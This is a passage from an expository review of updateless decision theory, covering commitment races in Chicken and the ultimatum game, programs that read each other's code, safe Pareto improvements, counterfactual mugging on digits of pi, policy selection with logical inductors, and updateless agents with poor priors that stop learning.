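Yudkowsky's own remedy comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who considers $5 fair could reject anything less, but would then get nothing from a proposer who offers $4. Yudkowsky suggests accepting $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so she expects just under $5 and would do better by offering an even split. The responder still usually gets the $4. The responder accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9. The same rule applies whether or not the proposer committed to her offer beforehand.

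Proposers can use this method too. The Alignment Forum entry *ultimatum game* describes a proposer facing a responder who rejects any offer below $9. The proposer can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which gives the responder an average of $4.50, less than he would get by accepting a fair split.

Applied to Chicken, the method tells an agent facing a committed driver to yield with a probability *y* that makes her commitment unprofitable. She expects

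$$y - 10(1-y) = 11y - 10$$

which is negative if *y* is below 10/11, or about 91%. If the agent yields 90% of the time, she loses an average of 0.1 instead of gaining 1. The agent itself averages −1.9 against her, compared with −1 if it always yields and −10 if it never does. Suppose again that a fraction *h* of opponents have committed regardless, and a further fraction *k* will commit only if it pays. Always yielding costs *h* + *k*, while yielding 90% of the time costs 1.9*h*. With *h* at 5%, the second policy is better if *k* is above 4.5%.

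The method therefore works only if enough opponents learn the agent's policy before they commit and care about the losses it will cause them. DiGiovanni has similarly objected that an opponent may have committed because of its own prior, and may refuse to revise that prior for fear of losing bargaining power. The agent also needs to know the opponent's payoffs. An opponent who would lose only 2 in a crash, for example, gains an average of 0.7 by committing against an agent that yields 90% of the time.

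Disagreements about fairness do less damage but still waste something. When A demands 100 and leaves B 50, B can accept with a probability just under two thirds, so that A expects slightly less than the 66.7 that B considers fair. B then averages about 33. This is much better than fighting, but both players could do better by agreeing on either division. The entry on the ultimatum game likewise notes that the expected payoffs are not on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

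Soto argues that an opponent could use the same method against the responder's standard of fairness. The opponent could punish the responder more severely the further his standard is from hers, so that his best option is to adopt hers. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents won't play in a way that rewards an opponent for being one step more sophisticated, and that he would refuse unfair offers from anyone who tried this. Soto asks why most agents should share this rule, which is already a view about fairness. A responder who refuses also loses whatever was on offer.

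### Programs that read each other's code

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The simplest program in its prisoner's dilemma examples is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit the same CliqueBot, neither can gain by submitting a different program, but two CliqueBots whose code differs even slightly will both defect.

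In Chicken, the same mismatch could be much worse. A program could yield to an exact copy of itself and go straight against anything else. Two copies of this program get 0 each, and a player who switches to another program gets −1 or −10. But two versions that differ only in a comment will crash.

A milder program could go straight only 10% of the time against other programs. An opponent running a different program then averages −0.1 whether it yields or goes straight, so nobody gains by switching. Two mismatched versions of the milder program also lose only 0.1 each on average.

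Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe programs that can cooperate without having identical code. Some cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Another, called εGroundedFairBot, cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The 1% prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Copying a defector is safe in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best response. In Chicken, a program that copied an opponent who always goes straight would crash 99% of the time. The likely crash would deter a player who had yet to choose a program, but copying would be ruinous against a player whose program was already fixed.

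These solutions assume that each program can read the other accurately and that nobody can change a program afterwards. They also allow more than one stable outcome. If one player submits a program that always goes straight and the other submits one that always yields, neither can gain by switching. The players are therefore playing Chicken over which programs to submit, and a player who can visibly submit first has the same advantage as the driver who throws out her steering wheel. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this approach relies on the people submitting the programs to be rational and does not address how an agent itself should reason.

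### Making a crash less costly

Agents could also keep their strategies and reduce the harm from failure. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes studying changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. Such changes don't shift bargaining power, and the parties don't have to agree about what is fair.

Suppose both drivers install brakes that stop the cars just before they collide, and agree that each will pay 3 if the brakes engage. Every other outcome stays the same. If they drive as they would have without the brakes, nobody can end up worse off, and two drivers who would have crashed lose 3 each instead of 10.

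The improvement depends on drivers continuing to choose as though a collision meant a loss of 10. A driver who uses 3 instead of 10 in the calculation will commit whenever *h* is below one third, rather than one tenth. If everyone does this and a third of drivers commit, the average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.33, so the brakes have made everybody worse off.

An early version of the idea used "surrogate goals" to do this. An agent that fears some harm comes to care just as much about avoiding a harmless substitute, so that others threaten it with the substitute instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

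Finding a suitable change can be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. They give efficient algorithms for deciding whether an improvement exists in some versions of the problem, but prove that other versions are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The parties may also refuse a change that would help them all. DiGiovanni warns that agents might lock in commitments that rule out such a change, or weaken the other side's incentive to agree to it. For example, a driver who has already thrown out her steering wheel has a reason to reject the brakes if she thinks they would make her opponent less likely to yield.

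## Mathematical facts the agent could work out

A driver who works out that the other driver has committed to going straight has learned something without observing anything. Under the updateless rule, an agent sets aside its observations when it picks a policy, but the rule doesn't cover what the agent can calculate. Like most theories of choice, it assumes that agents already know every mathematical truth. The prior therefore assigns probability 1 to whatever a calculation would show, so an updateless agent uses the results of all its calculations without having decided to.

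### Calculating the forecast

Agent Simulates Predictor, Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, shows what an agent can lose this way. The predictor lacks the computing power to simulate the agent, but she knows which decision theory it follows and roughly how much computing power it has. The agent can run her whole forecasting procedure and see the result.

Suppose the agent follows UDT and runs the predictor's procedure. It then assigns the forecast a probability of 1 whatever it does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, by reasoning that such an agent will calculate her forecast, treat it as fixed and take both boxes. So she leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run her procedure would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

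Doing the calculation harms the agent in the same way as seeing through the glass does in the transparent version. An updateless agent ignores what it sees through the glass, but its decision rule does not require it to ignore a conclusion that follows from what it knew at the start.

The agent can avoid the loss by deciding before it calculates. It doesn't know the forecast then, but it knows that the forecast will match its decision. Whatever the calculation shows, a decision to take one box is worth $1,000,000 and a decision to take both is worth $1,000. Once it has decided to take one box, it can safely run the calculation, find that the box is full and still leave the $1,000 in the other.

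The predictor has to be able to follow this early decision. If the agent calculated first and then decided to one-box through reasoning too complicated for her to follow, she might still expect it to take both boxes, and the agent would get an empty box. The payoff then depends on how the agent reaches its choice as well as on what it does, so it is doubtful that the problem is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

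*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Slepnev's game in which extra computing power hurts in the same way. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their own number; otherwise both get nothing. An agent that simulates the human and treats the result as fixed does best by writing 10 minus the human's number. A human who expects this can write 9 and leave the agent with 1. An agent that fixed its number before simulating could insist on 5, and a human who foresaw this would write 5 too. The agent could also insist on 9, which brings back the race to commit.

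### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent that decides early collects the million itself. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) covers a harder case, in which the agent pays and would have gained only if a mathematical fact had been different. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to any agent that would have paid had it been even.

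An agent that hasn't calculated the 10,000th digit of pi gives odd and even equal chances, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. But while a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, the digit could not have been different, so the branch with the prize is impossible.

The results for a group of agents also change. If Omega tosses a separate coin for each of 1,000 payers, about half collect $10,000, but if it asks all 1,000 about the same digit, each of them loses $100. Payers gain money on average only if Omega asks about many different digits, some of which are odd.

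Omega also needs a way to work out what an agent would have done if the digit had been different. Nesov imagines that the agent's program contains a step that checks whether the digit is odd. Omega replaces its result with the opposite answer and runs the rest of the program. Nesov also suggests treating the position of the digit as the random element. The 10,001st digit is 5, so an Omega that tossed a coin to choose between the two positions would be playing the original game.

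cousin_it's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the main argument for paying. Suppose an AI system must write a program that will face this mugging, and the system receives whatever the program wins. The system can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. Writing a program that pays when asked amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A system that considers the two equally likely will accept. So if an agent calculates the digit and then refuses to pay, its less capable earlier self would have wanted to replace it.

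A commenter on that post adds that the two kinds of ignorance can be hard to tell apart. If a safe contains the answer to an ordinary factual question, and its combination is the solution to a math problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the solution.

cousin_it calls the conclusion startling. An agent that accepts it must go on making bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, after it has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4. A commenter on Nesov's post asks whether he would still pay if Omega offered the prize on condition that 0 were odd and, if not, what is special about a digit of pi. Nesov answers that an agent's knowledge of the digit comes from one place in its mind, while its knowledge of which small numbers are even runs through nearly everything it thinks. Changing the second would be much harder, but he sees only a difference of degree.

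The commenter concludes that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true, because the answer depends on how Omega's program handles the statement. Omega can, however, objectively determine what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, by running the agent with that message. But a capable agent can check the message. If the digit really is even, it refuses and loses nothing. If Omega is only simulating the announcement, the agent finds that the digit is odd, realizes that it is in a simulation, and pays. This policy has a prior value of $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

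Omega can prevent this by altering the agent's calculation as well as the message. An agent that knows this can't trust its own result, since "even" could mean that the digit is even or that Omega has tampered with the program. Another commenter points out that such an agent has a reason to pay without believing that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise, because it doesn't know whether it is the real agent, much like an agent that might be the simulation in Newcomb's problem.

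*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues that tampering doesn't produce a well-defined alternative. A sophisticated agent has many ways of calculating a digit of pi, some of them disguised or self-checking. To keep the lie consistent, Omega would have to alter all of these methods and everything connected with them, and eventually the whole of mathematics. If it alters only the methods it can find, two agents with the same policy can get different results. Suppose the digit is really odd, and both agents refuse to pay when their own calculation confirms Omega's announcement and pay when it doesn't. The agent whose method Omega missed detects the lie and wins the prize, while the one whose method Omega altered believes the lie and wins nothing. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, and that paying has more to do with controlling what the predictor calculates than with caring about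 impossible worlds.

It also matters how Omega chose the fact. If Omega looks for digits it already knows to be even, an agent that pays loses $100 every time. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant says that an agent should certainly refuse an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and attaches its prizes to them. cousin_it's argument works only if the agent's earlier self would have considered the fact equally likely to go either way, given what it knew, including about Omega.

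### Short, medium and long proofs

In the same comments, cousin_it gives a model in which an agent with limited reasoning pays. The agent can search only short proofs, while the predictor can search medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof can determine whether the digit is odd or even.

If the digit is even, an agent that pays loses $100. If it is odd, the agent gets $10,000 provided that the predictor can prove the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays". In every other case the agent gets nothing. The agent searches all short proofs of statements of the form

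$$\text{if I do } X, \text{ I get } Y \text{ if the digit is even and } Z \text{ if it is odd}$$

and then does the *X* with the highest total *Y* + *Z*. Adding the two payoffs gives each possibility equal weight.

The agent can show that the predictor would simulate it and see it pay, so it finds a short proof that paying yields −100 and 10,000, for a total of 9,900. Refusing could beat this only by yielding 0 and 10,000, which would require the predictor to have a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove by simulation that the agent refuses. Together, these two proofs would give a medium-length proof that the digit isn't even. By assumption no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

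This result supports updateless reasoning less than it seems to, because the agent can't prove that refusing would lose it the reward. cousin_it stipulated that the digit is hard to calculate, but the agent can't prove that it is. As far as the agent can tell, a medium-length proof might show that the digit is odd. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" would then be provable for every agent, since anything follows from a false premise, and the predictor would reward refusers too. Ruling this out would be at least as hard as proving that no medium-length proof leads to a contradiction, which short proofs can't do.

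The agent therefore never finds a value for refusing, and it pays because paying is the only option it has evaluated. The same program would pay $100 for a prize of $10, since −90 would still be the only total it found. cousin_it sees a general difficulty here, because an agent too weak to calculate a digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate.

Demski replies that the agent doesn't need a proof. It could judge from experience, or from the assumptions behind cryptography, that the predictor probably can't do a particular calculation. cousin_it grants that this might work. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program that looks good by its current probabilities, and run that program from then on.

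### How long to think first

Demski finds it difficult to say how long the agent should think before choosing a program. An agent that stops very early has such poor beliefs that it may choose a terrible program, while one that thinks for too long works out the digit and no longer wants to pay. His example is a mugging based on whether a large, randomly generated number is prime. An agent can know many rules of thumb about primes without knowing the answer, and it isn't clear how many of them it should use.

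Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it isn't prime and gives $10,000 to payers if it is. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1/101:

| What the agent has worked out | Probability of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| How rare primes of this size are | about 1/230 | −$56 |
| Also that the number is odd | about 1/115 | −$12 |
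| Also that it isn't divisible by 3 | about 1/77 | $32 |
| That it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

The best policy changes three times as the agent learns more. With a coin, the obvious time to evaluate the policy is just before the toss. Here, each row is a possible prior, and the first row is both the least informed and the most favorable to paying.

An agent might also know too much from the start. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes trying to keep an agent uncertain about pi by not telling it which mathematical theory it is dealing with. This fails because a sequence that follows pi forever has a much shorter description than one that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it. A powerful enough learner that sees the opening digits therefore expects the rest of pi, even if nobody has told it any arithmetic.

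### Policy selection with a logical inductor

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a definite procedure for deciding early. The procedure uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016). The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices are poor estimates at first and improve as the market runs.

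The agent runs the market for a short time and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market for much longer and gives the later prices to the policy, which picks the act. The later prices have the same role as the racing tip did for the updateless gambler. The policy can respond to them in any way, but the agent chose that response using its earlier probabilities.

In the mugging, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early market. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it takes one box as long as the predictor has enough computing power to follow the early choice. If the predictor fills the box whenever she thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can raise its average slightly, to almost $1,000,050, by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise.

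The agent can still use its full computing power when that helps. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), in which cousin_it describes a related method, illustrates this with an ordinary bet on a digit of pi. An agent that chose its bet by the early probabilities would be guessing, but one that chooses a program can pick a program that calculates the digit first and bets accordingly. The same agent can still ignore that digit when Omega asks for $100.

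Another of Demski's examples resembles Schwarz's case of the man whose father followed FDT. A creator runs an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection leads it to plant them if the agent's existence is still uncertain in the early market. If the agent starts with facts about its own code or with sensory data, it may infer that it exists before it has chosen a policy, and policy selection then comes too late to make it plant the flowers.

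Demski calls the procedure a dirty trick because it doesn't tell the agent when to stop the early market. Stopping sooner makes the agent pay in muggings based on easier calculations, but also makes it take "crazier possibilities" seriously. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggests letting an even earlier market decide how to choose the policy. Soto replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but the first stage will make sillier decisions. He thinks that, as with commitments in Chicken, no rule works for every prior, though some stopping point may work well for the problems an agent is likely to meet.

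### Using every calculation but no observation

A commenter on Soto's 2024 essay proposes avoiding the question of timing with an agent that ignores its observations when it evaluates policies, as UDT does, but uses everything it can calculate. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay when Omega's coin landed tails.

This agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 in Agent Simulates Predictor. It also refuses to pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of pi it can calculate, although its earlier self would have valued paying at $4,950. The commenter accepts these losses because he expects muggings based on mathematics to be rare. An agent that saw one coming could also bind itself in advance, for example by building another agent that would pay. Soto thinks the agent would then be choosing its commitment before it had thought much about anything,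 so the commitment could be a bad one.

Soto has two objections to the position itself. The first is that there is no sharp line between calculations and observations, for which he cites the philosopher W. V. Quine. An agent that works out the digit in its head has made a calculation, and one that reads the digit off a pocket calculator has made an observation. It would be odd if the first should refuse Omega and the second should pay. The commenter answers that one can define the line by specifying which inputs come from outside the agent. This settles what the agent will do, but reading the calculator still counts as an observation, so the odd result remains. Soto doesn't insist on the objection, and is willing to suppose that all the agents that matter would draw the line in the same place.

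*Doubts about Updatelessness* divides the facts differently. An agent should use any information that the predictor would hold fixed when working out what the agent would have done, whether it comes from calculation or observation. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1 to agents that would have paid $1 if it were 0. Before the game, the agent may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents. If the agent looks and pays only when the second bit is 1, its prior value is

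$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \$0.625$$

So the agent gains 12.5 cents by looking, provided that Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the first one coming out differently. If Omega would change the second bit too, the agent should choose its policy without using that bit. This rule handles the calculator easily, but it requires the agent to know how the predictor imagines the alternative, which is in dispute for a digit of pi.

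Soto's second objection is that an opponent may have committed early, like the driver without a steering wheel. In the game with numbers from 0 to 10, such an opponent writes 9 and the agent that uses every calculation accepts 1. This advantage would disappear if every agent used all its calculations, but Soto thinks it fairly unlikely that all superintelligent systems would give it up. Muggings about pi may never happen, but he expects bargaining to produce situations with the same structure. The commenter doubts that this favors setting calculations aside, since in Soto's own bargaining examples the agents that do so are the ones that end up in a disastrous conflict.

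## What happens when the prior is wrong

An agent that ignores its observations, its calculations or both still needs probabilities to choose a policy. Most of the dilemmas so far stipulated that the coin was fair and Omega was honest, and the agent's prior agreed. A real agent has to start from whatever prior it has. If that prior is poor, an updating agent can recover as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps judging policies by its original prior.

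### The same coin every week

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski describes a version of counterfactual mugging that repeats every week with a single coin toss. Omega announces that the coin landed tails and collects $100. A week later it asks for another $100 over the same toss, and explains that it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

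By the prior, each payment is worth $4,950, just as in the single mugging. After *n* weeks the agent has certainly lost $100*n*, while the prior value of those payments is $4,950*n*. Over 50 years it hands over $260,000, and all it can set against this is the $26 million that it would have received after heads. A UDT agent pays every time. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford it, values each dollar equally, and discounts later payments so that the endless sum stays finite.)

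Demski expects that many people who would happily pay in the first week will feel foolish by the hundredth. But the agent already knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails, and it learns nothing more about the coin after that. One commenter says the case is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Dai has no objection to paying every week. If the first payment was right, the hundredth seems right too, unless money is running short. Demski concedes that the example persuades only people who already share his unease, and he now relies more on a different one.

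### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and 50% to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, so they reward any agent whose policy matches what an updating theory would choose, apart from its response to their own offer. The agent is in fact on Earth, and Omega tells it that the coin landed tails.

If the lizards' reward is worth *R*, the policy of paying Omega has a prior value of 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing has a prior value of 0.5*R*. A UDT agent therefore refuses whenever *R* exceeds $4,950, even though it is certain that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard.

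The even odds make the example vivid, but the lizards don't need them. If Lizard World has a prior probability of ℓ, the agent refuses when

$$\ell R > 4{,}950\,(1-\ell)$$

At a probability of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough. No-mega, an imagined predictor who pays agents for refusing Omega, has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Demski points out that the shorthand "UDT pays in counterfactual mugging" assumes three things: the agent has lived for a while and learned about the world, it has good evidence that it now faces Omega, and nothing else in its prior favors a different policy. The third is a large assumption for an updateless agent. Conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent must give some probability to a great many worlds if it is to learn which kind it lives in. Theoretical work commonly uses the Solomonoff distribution, which covers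 every computable world and favors those with short descriptions. This prior includes lizard worlds, which an updating agent discards on seeing Earth but an updateless agent continues to count at their original weight.

A commenter objects that a broad prior also includes worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward, so the rewards and punishments might cancel. But if $1 billion is at stake in both kinds of world, a difference of five in a million between their probabilities outweighs the $4,950 at stake on Earth. Demski accepts part of the objection. He had written that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably not learn. He now says only that remote possibilities will often influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch, unless someone designs the prior to avoid this. How often depends on the prior, and nobody has calculated it.

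### Do updating agents have the same problem?

Dai doubts that this problem is specific to UDT. An updating agent might start out fairly confident that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward it after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. Dai suggests that both kinds of agent need a reasonable prior, and that working out what makes a prior reasonable is a philosophical problem.

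Demski answers that updating agents have ways of dealing with such gods that don't work on lizards. Evidence can lower the probability of a god who makes false predictions. A preference for simple hypotheses counts against a god with an elaborate interest in apples. A teacher can also correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. None of this reduces the weight that Lizard World had at the start, which is the only weight a UDT agent uses. Lizard World isn't especially complicated either, because the lizards might reward updating in every world, and then the hypothesis needn't mention Earth. Demski grants that if the lizards can give only limited utility, spreading it over many worlds leaves less to influence conduct on Earth.

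Dai's god is a better example than this reply allows, since no evidence could refute a god who never intervenes. Updating and updateless agents therefore both depend on their original prior about him. They differ over worlds that the agent can tell apart from its own. Once an agent's observations rule out such a world, mistakes in its prior about that world stop mattering if it updates, but still matter if it is updateless.

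### Puppies and rainbows

Sometimes an updateless agent learns without difficulty. In a reply to Demski, cousin_it describes two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long calculation will show which is which. Opening an envelope at random loses $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent that can't finish the calculation opens neither. If it has time, its best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100.

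Demski gives an example where this breaks down. The makers of a superintelligent AI system don't know whether people ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. Within three seconds of being switched on, the system will have seen enough of people to know which they value, and it will then fill the universe with one or the other. Rainbows are worth 100 if people value them, and puppies, which are harder to make, are worth 90 if people value them.

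In the simpler version, each hypothesis about values counts only what the system makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. In the other version, each hypothesis counts what the system makes in both worlds. Demski calls these second hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor.

| Policy | Prior value if only the true world counts | Prior value if both worlds count |
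|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, a UDT agent finds out what people value and makes it, just as an updating agent would, because what it does in one world doesn't affect the payoff in the other, as in the horse race without a sponsor. In the second version, it fills the universe with rainbows whatever it sees, even if it learns within seconds that people love puppies.

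The agent can stop learning even if the values are only partly nosy. Suppose each hypothesis gives the other world a weight of *w*. Always making rainbows is then worth 50(1 + *w*), and making what people value is still worth 95, so the agent stops learning once *w* exceeds 0.9. If puppies were worth only 50, it would stop once *w* exceeded 0.5.

A person can value puppies in a world that doesn't exist, because the real world can contain facts about what would have happened there, such as the result of a detailed simulation, and the person's values can depend on those facts. Demski thinks that mathematics alone supplies enough of them. Someone who cares about the patterns in an abstract computation, and not just about the copies running on actual computers, has values of this sort. Beliefs can also create the dependence. If Omega creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world according to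 what the system would have done in the rainbow world, even a hypothesis under which only the puppies in its own world matter becomes nosy. Lizard World is nosy in this second way.

cousin_it thinks that if both hypotheses really are indifferent to which world they are in, rainbows are the right answer because they are cheaper. Demski agrees, provided that the even odds describe what people want. He disagrees if people have definite values and the odds describe their ignorance of them. In that case, always making rainbows risks a catastrophe that the system could have avoided by looking. Another commenter would simply tell the system to count only what it makes in the world it is in. This brings back the first version, but Demski is reluctant to rule out nosy values by decree, because human values may well be nosy.

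### Two conditions for learning

Demski states two conditions that an updateless agent might meet in order to learn. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the agent's prior, and let *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the probabilities it would have at each later time if it conditioned on everything observed by then.

An agent satisfies **learning-UDT** if, for every *n*, there is a time *t*<sub>*n*</sub> after which all its decisions maximize expected utility according to *P*<sub>*n*</sub>. This includes the original prior, *P*<sub>0</sub>, so the agent eventually does what plain UDT would do with that prior and with each later one. This is possible only if the same decisions are eventually optimal under all of these priors.

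In the repeated mugging, paying is better every week by *P*<sub>0</sub> but worse by *P*<sub>1</sub>, which includes the result of the toss, so no agent facing that Omega can satisfy the condition. Learning-UDT keeps the updateless rule but narrows the prior, which has to exclude endless muggings that depend on one coin toss and anything else that ties one branch to another forever. Demski compares this to assuming that an environment contains no traps. Learning theorists often need that assumption because an agent can't safely explore if it might fall into an irreversible disaster. He doesn't claim that the world lacks traps or endless ties between branches, and he leaves open whether a prior can exclude the ties and still be broad enough to learn from.

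**Eventual learning** changes the rule instead. At each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the probabilities *P*<sub>*f*(*t*)</sub>, where *f* increases without bound. The agent therefore decides using out-of-date beliefs, but it eventually updates on each observation.

Suppose *f*(*t*) is *t*/10 rounded down, with *t* in weeks, and the agent hears about the toss in week 1. It uses *P*<sub>0</sub> for the first nine weeks and pays $900 in all. From week 10 it uses probabilities that include the toss, and refuses. By then its beliefs also include the fact that it is on Earth, so the lizards no longer affect its decisions. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying as long as Omega keeps coming, because it always decides using beliefs from before the latest toss.

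This agent gives up consistency over time. According to *P*<sub>0</sub>, each payment after the ninth week is still worth $4,950, so in week 1 the agent would like to bind itself to keep paying. It can also miss out on the gain from a single mugging if Omega announces the result in week 1 and doesn't ask for money until week 10. There is also no rule for how fast *f* should grow, just as there was none for when the agent with a logical inductor should stop its early market. Even a fully updating agent, with *f*(*t*) = *t*, satisfies the condition.

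Demski doesn't put eventual learning forward as a requirement of rationality. He imagines a critic who says that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He replies that nobody had proved that UDT would keep itself either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior probably wouldn't. (Results of this kind for several versions of UDT do now exist in outline, in a paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), *Understanding Trust*.)

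A commenter objects, much as Soto argues about Chicken, that no update is safe in every environment. Demski would settle for accepting Omega's offer sometimes, which collects part of the gain and limits the loss. In the example above, nine payments have a prior value of $44,550 and can cost at most $900. The commenter answers that for any particular payment, the agent still has to choose between pursuing the gain and avoiding the loss.

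### Revising the prior without updating on what one sees

An agent's prior can also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility the agent has never conceived of, which is different from thinking it unlikely. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes two ways an updateless agent might respond when such a possibility occurs to it. A "closed-minded" agent sticks to its plan. An "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset, judging by its present understanding, and switches to the best policy by that prior among those that fit what it has already done.

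One example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first, after perfectly foreseeing Alice's policy. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he yields, −1 if she yields to him, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, because she expects him to foresee this and yield. But he goes straight, and she now considers for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning he goes straight against everybody.

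A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan. An open-minded Alice asks what probability *c* she should have given to the predictor being crazy. Under the revised prior, she loses 10*c* on average with a policy of going straight and 1 with a policy of yielding when he goes straight. She therefore yields if *c* is above 10%, as it is if she thinks she should have given the two types equal odds.

She is still updateless, because she doesn't condition on what he has just done. At *c* = 5% her policy is to go straight. A normal predictor would have yielded to that policy, so she can be certain that this one is crazy and that she is about to crash. She goes straight anyway, whereas an updating Alice would yield.

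Being open-minded can leave Alice open to exploitation. If *c* is above 10%, a normal predictor can foresee that going straight will make Alice consider crazy predictors and yield. He therefore goes straight and she loses 1, whereas he would have yielded if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be safe from this kind of exploitation and also follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy. The alternative is to keep the old plan whenever changing it would invite exploitation, but then Alice crashes into crazy predictors more often than she now thinks worthwhile.

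One contributor to *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* grants that an agent can better avoid these problems if its prior allows for things it hasn't thought of, but argues that a prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

Open-mindedness in this sense doesn't solve the problem of the lizards, which affects agents with very broad priors. An agent whose prior covers every computable world has no computable world left to discover. The idea's originators also had in mind a second reason to revise a prior, which is finding better principles for setting priors. That could help, because an agent might come to think that it should never have taken lizards seriously.

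Demski imagines a critic who sees no reason for such second thoughts, because an agent's prior is the best description of the world it can give. The critic argues that an agent estimating how useful various beliefs would be for its later decisions will rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. The critic answers that Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as another observation and choose a policy for responding to them. That works if Alice can represent every form Bob's beliefs might take, which she can't if his mind is as large as hers. An agent trying to foresee its own improved principles faces the same problem.

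Revising a prior is harder to distinguish from updating on an observation than these definitions suggest. Alice thought of crazy predictors because she saw one go straight, so her observations affect which prior she uses, and an opponent can choose what to show her. A greater difficulty is the phrase "should have had", whose meaning Macé and colleagues leave open. After hearing that Omega's coin landed tails, an agent might say that, by its present understanding, it should have given tails a probability of 1, which would be updating on the toss. To keep the distinction, the agent needs principles for setting priors that it can apply without using the result of the toss. But people come to favor principles partly by observing how well they have worked.

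One proposed rule, "reverse Bayesianism", would limit the revision. Under this rule, an agent that thought one hypothesis twice as likely as another must still think so when a third occurs to it. The rule doesn't set the probability of the new hypothesis, which determines whether Alice yields. Critics cited by Macé and colleagues add that discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old hypotheses, in which case their ratio should change. The name "open-minded" comes from a related theory about adding hypotheses to a prior. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether agents who follow that theory arrive at the truth.

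Demski's LessWrong entry, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, defines the idea more broadly, as any approach that lets some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. This definition includes eventual learning and leaves open which changes to allow.

### Letting the branches bargain

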